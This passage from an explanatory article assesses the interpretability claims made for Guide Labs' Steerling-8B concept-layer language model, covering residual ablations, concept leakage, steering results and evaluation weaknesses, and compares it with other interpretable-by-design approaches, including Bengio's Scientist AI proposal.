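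Guide Labs built much less into Steerling-8B than the old chess programmers built into their programs, although its library of 33,732 human-readable concepts looks like the kind of structure Sutton warned about. Training determined how the model recognises each concept and which words should follow from it. The model can also pass anything the library lacks through the unnamed concepts and the residual.

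The researchers trained a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no residual. Its loss stayed well above that of a model with the residual throughout training. On HellaSwag, where guessing scores 25%, the test model scored about 31% and the other model 36%. Removing the residual did serious damage, as Sutton would have expected, even though the constraint was still loose because the test model kept its unnamed concepts. The researchers kept the residual because they didn't know how the damage would grow with scale.

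The scaling results therefore answer Sutton's argument only for a model that can bypass its named concepts. Such a model's disadvantage did not visibly grow over the range that Guide Labs tested, but Sutton's argument is about the long run, and the largest current models use far more computing than Steerling-8B did. Nobody has tested whether a language model that must predict through named concepts alone could match ordinary models as computing grows, and the one experiment in that direction had poor results.

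### How much the named concepts explain

The formula for a word's score covers only the last step of the calculation. The 32 transformer layers below it compute the activation of 0.9 for "cooking", and they are as hard to follow as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that people can understand the whole model. To know how Steerling-8B will complete a new sentence, a user still has to run it to get the activations, so the concept layer does little to satisfy de Regt's criterion of intelligibility.

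The library also consists mostly of topics. If the model correctly answers that 17 × 23 is 391, the concept "arithmetic" might contribute to the score of every number, including wrong ones. The multiplication happens in the transformer, and a list of topics doesn't describe it.

The three parts add up exactly to *h* even if the concepts are meaningless, because the residual is whatever remains after subtraction. A researcher could take any existing language model, choose 33,732 random vectors, name them and write down an equally exact sum. Unless someone edits the activations, Steerling-8B's output is also the same as if the transformer's numbers had gone straight to the final step. Whether the concepts matter depends on how small the residual is and whether the names are right.

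The residual seems to be small. The concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions in the base model, and Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The model trained without a residual performed poorly, but a model may need the residual while it learns, even if it later depends on it much less.

But the 88% includes the unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues give no separate figure for the named ones. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to absorb everything the labels miss, so a high score could mean that the model relies on its library, or that it has moved most of the residual into 101,196 concepts that nobody has named. Researchers would have to interpret those after training, as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

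Even a named concept may carry information that its name doesn't indicate, which is called leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Suppose its activation is 0.9 in articles about men's teams and 0.7 in articles about women's teams. The output layer can use that difference to choose between "he" and "she". The score would still split exactly among the concepts, and removing "sports" would have exactly the predicted effect, but a user would wrongly conclude that only the topic had influenced the pronoun.

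Leakage is likely because the word loss rewards any useful information an activation can carry. In a test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used only its own activations from fairly early in training. The score for how well concepts' names matched the words they promote stalled at about 2.6 out of 5. The score reached about 3.7 when correct labels kept replacing half of the activations. For Steerling-8B, the researchers withdrew the labels only in the last stage of the base model's training, and the score held at 3.77.

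None of the four measures tests for leakage directly. The independence loss detects only linear correlations between the named and unnamed parts, and it can be zero while "sports" still contains information about gender. A better test would take many passages labeled "sports" and check whether another program can guess the gender from the activation.

The developers chose all four measures and trained the model directly to do well on three of them. The fourth, the match between names and words, depends on Mistral-Small, which wrote the tags, named the concepts and scored the labels. If Mistral-Small misinterprets a concept, it could make the same mistake at every stage and still give the result a high score. Human judges would be slower, but having them score even a few hundred randomly chosen concepts would make the result more convincing.

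A pseudonymous forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises the related objection that if training rewards activations for matching labels, a model could look interpretable even though the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This is wrong about the last step, where editing a concept does change a word's score, but it may be right about the decisions the transformer has already made by then.

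Attempts to steer the model provide some evidence on this point. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the transformer's numbers before they reached the concept layer. Another language model, Mistral-Small, then scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. After the main training run, steered text scored 1.07 for presence and 0.97 for quality, compared with 0.03 and 1.11 for text written without steering. When the researchers only named the concept in the prompt, the text scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering was.

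The researchers attribute the failures to the absence of such changes in training. After they trained the model to respond to them, the steering scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Users can therefore partly control what the model writes about, which a hospital or a publisher might value. But the exact formula for the last step did not guarantee that control, since it held equally well for the concepts that never responded to steering.

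The claim about training data needs a similar qualification. In its announcement, Guide Labs promises to show which training data "drove the output". According to the later account, the system only retrieves passages whose internal representations resemble the output's, which is not evidence that those passages caused the output.

### Other ways to build in interpretability

Gao, Meng and colleagues published their survey in April 2026 and sort interpretable language models by five design principles.

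| Principle | What people can read | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Each calculation, as a formula or curve | Additive models and KANs | Less flexible, slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Internal quantities that match named concepts | Concept bottlenecks | Needs labels and may lose accuracy |
| Representational decomposability | Internal numbers, split into separate parts | Backpack models, which add up fixed meanings for each word | Hard to keep the parts separate |
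| Explicit modularisation | Which specialised module handles an input | Mixture-of-experts models | Choosing modules complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | Small circuits that form during training | OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers | Harder to train, less capable |

Steerling-8B combines concept alignment with representational decomposability: it uses named concepts and is designed to keep the known and unknown parts separate. The survey counts a model as interpretable by design if changing its readable parts changes the output. This includes models that, like Steerling-8B, have side channels, although the survey describes them as less faithful in exchange for greater capability.

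Steerling-8B is also larger than most of the models in the survey, which criticizes the field for testing most such designs only at small or moderate scale. The survey also criticizes the lack of an accepted way to measure interpretability, and Steerling-8B doesn't provide one. A weight-sparse transformer makes the internal steps easier to trace, while a concept layer gives names to the results. Someone could combine them to address both weaknesses, though sparse training would still require a lot of computation.

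In a 2025 paper, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical change in what AI systems are for. Their system, Scientist AI, would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would propose theories that could account for the data, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. For example, it might give a 70% probability that a patient's fever comes from an infection and 20% that it comes from a drug reaction, and list the evidence for each. A scientist could check such theories without following the program that produced them, as with the simulation programs that ModelSMC writes. But the neural networks that generate the theories and estimate their probabilities could still be opaque, and a theory can be readable even if its estimated probability is wrong. The paper set out a research plan, not a working system.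 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.
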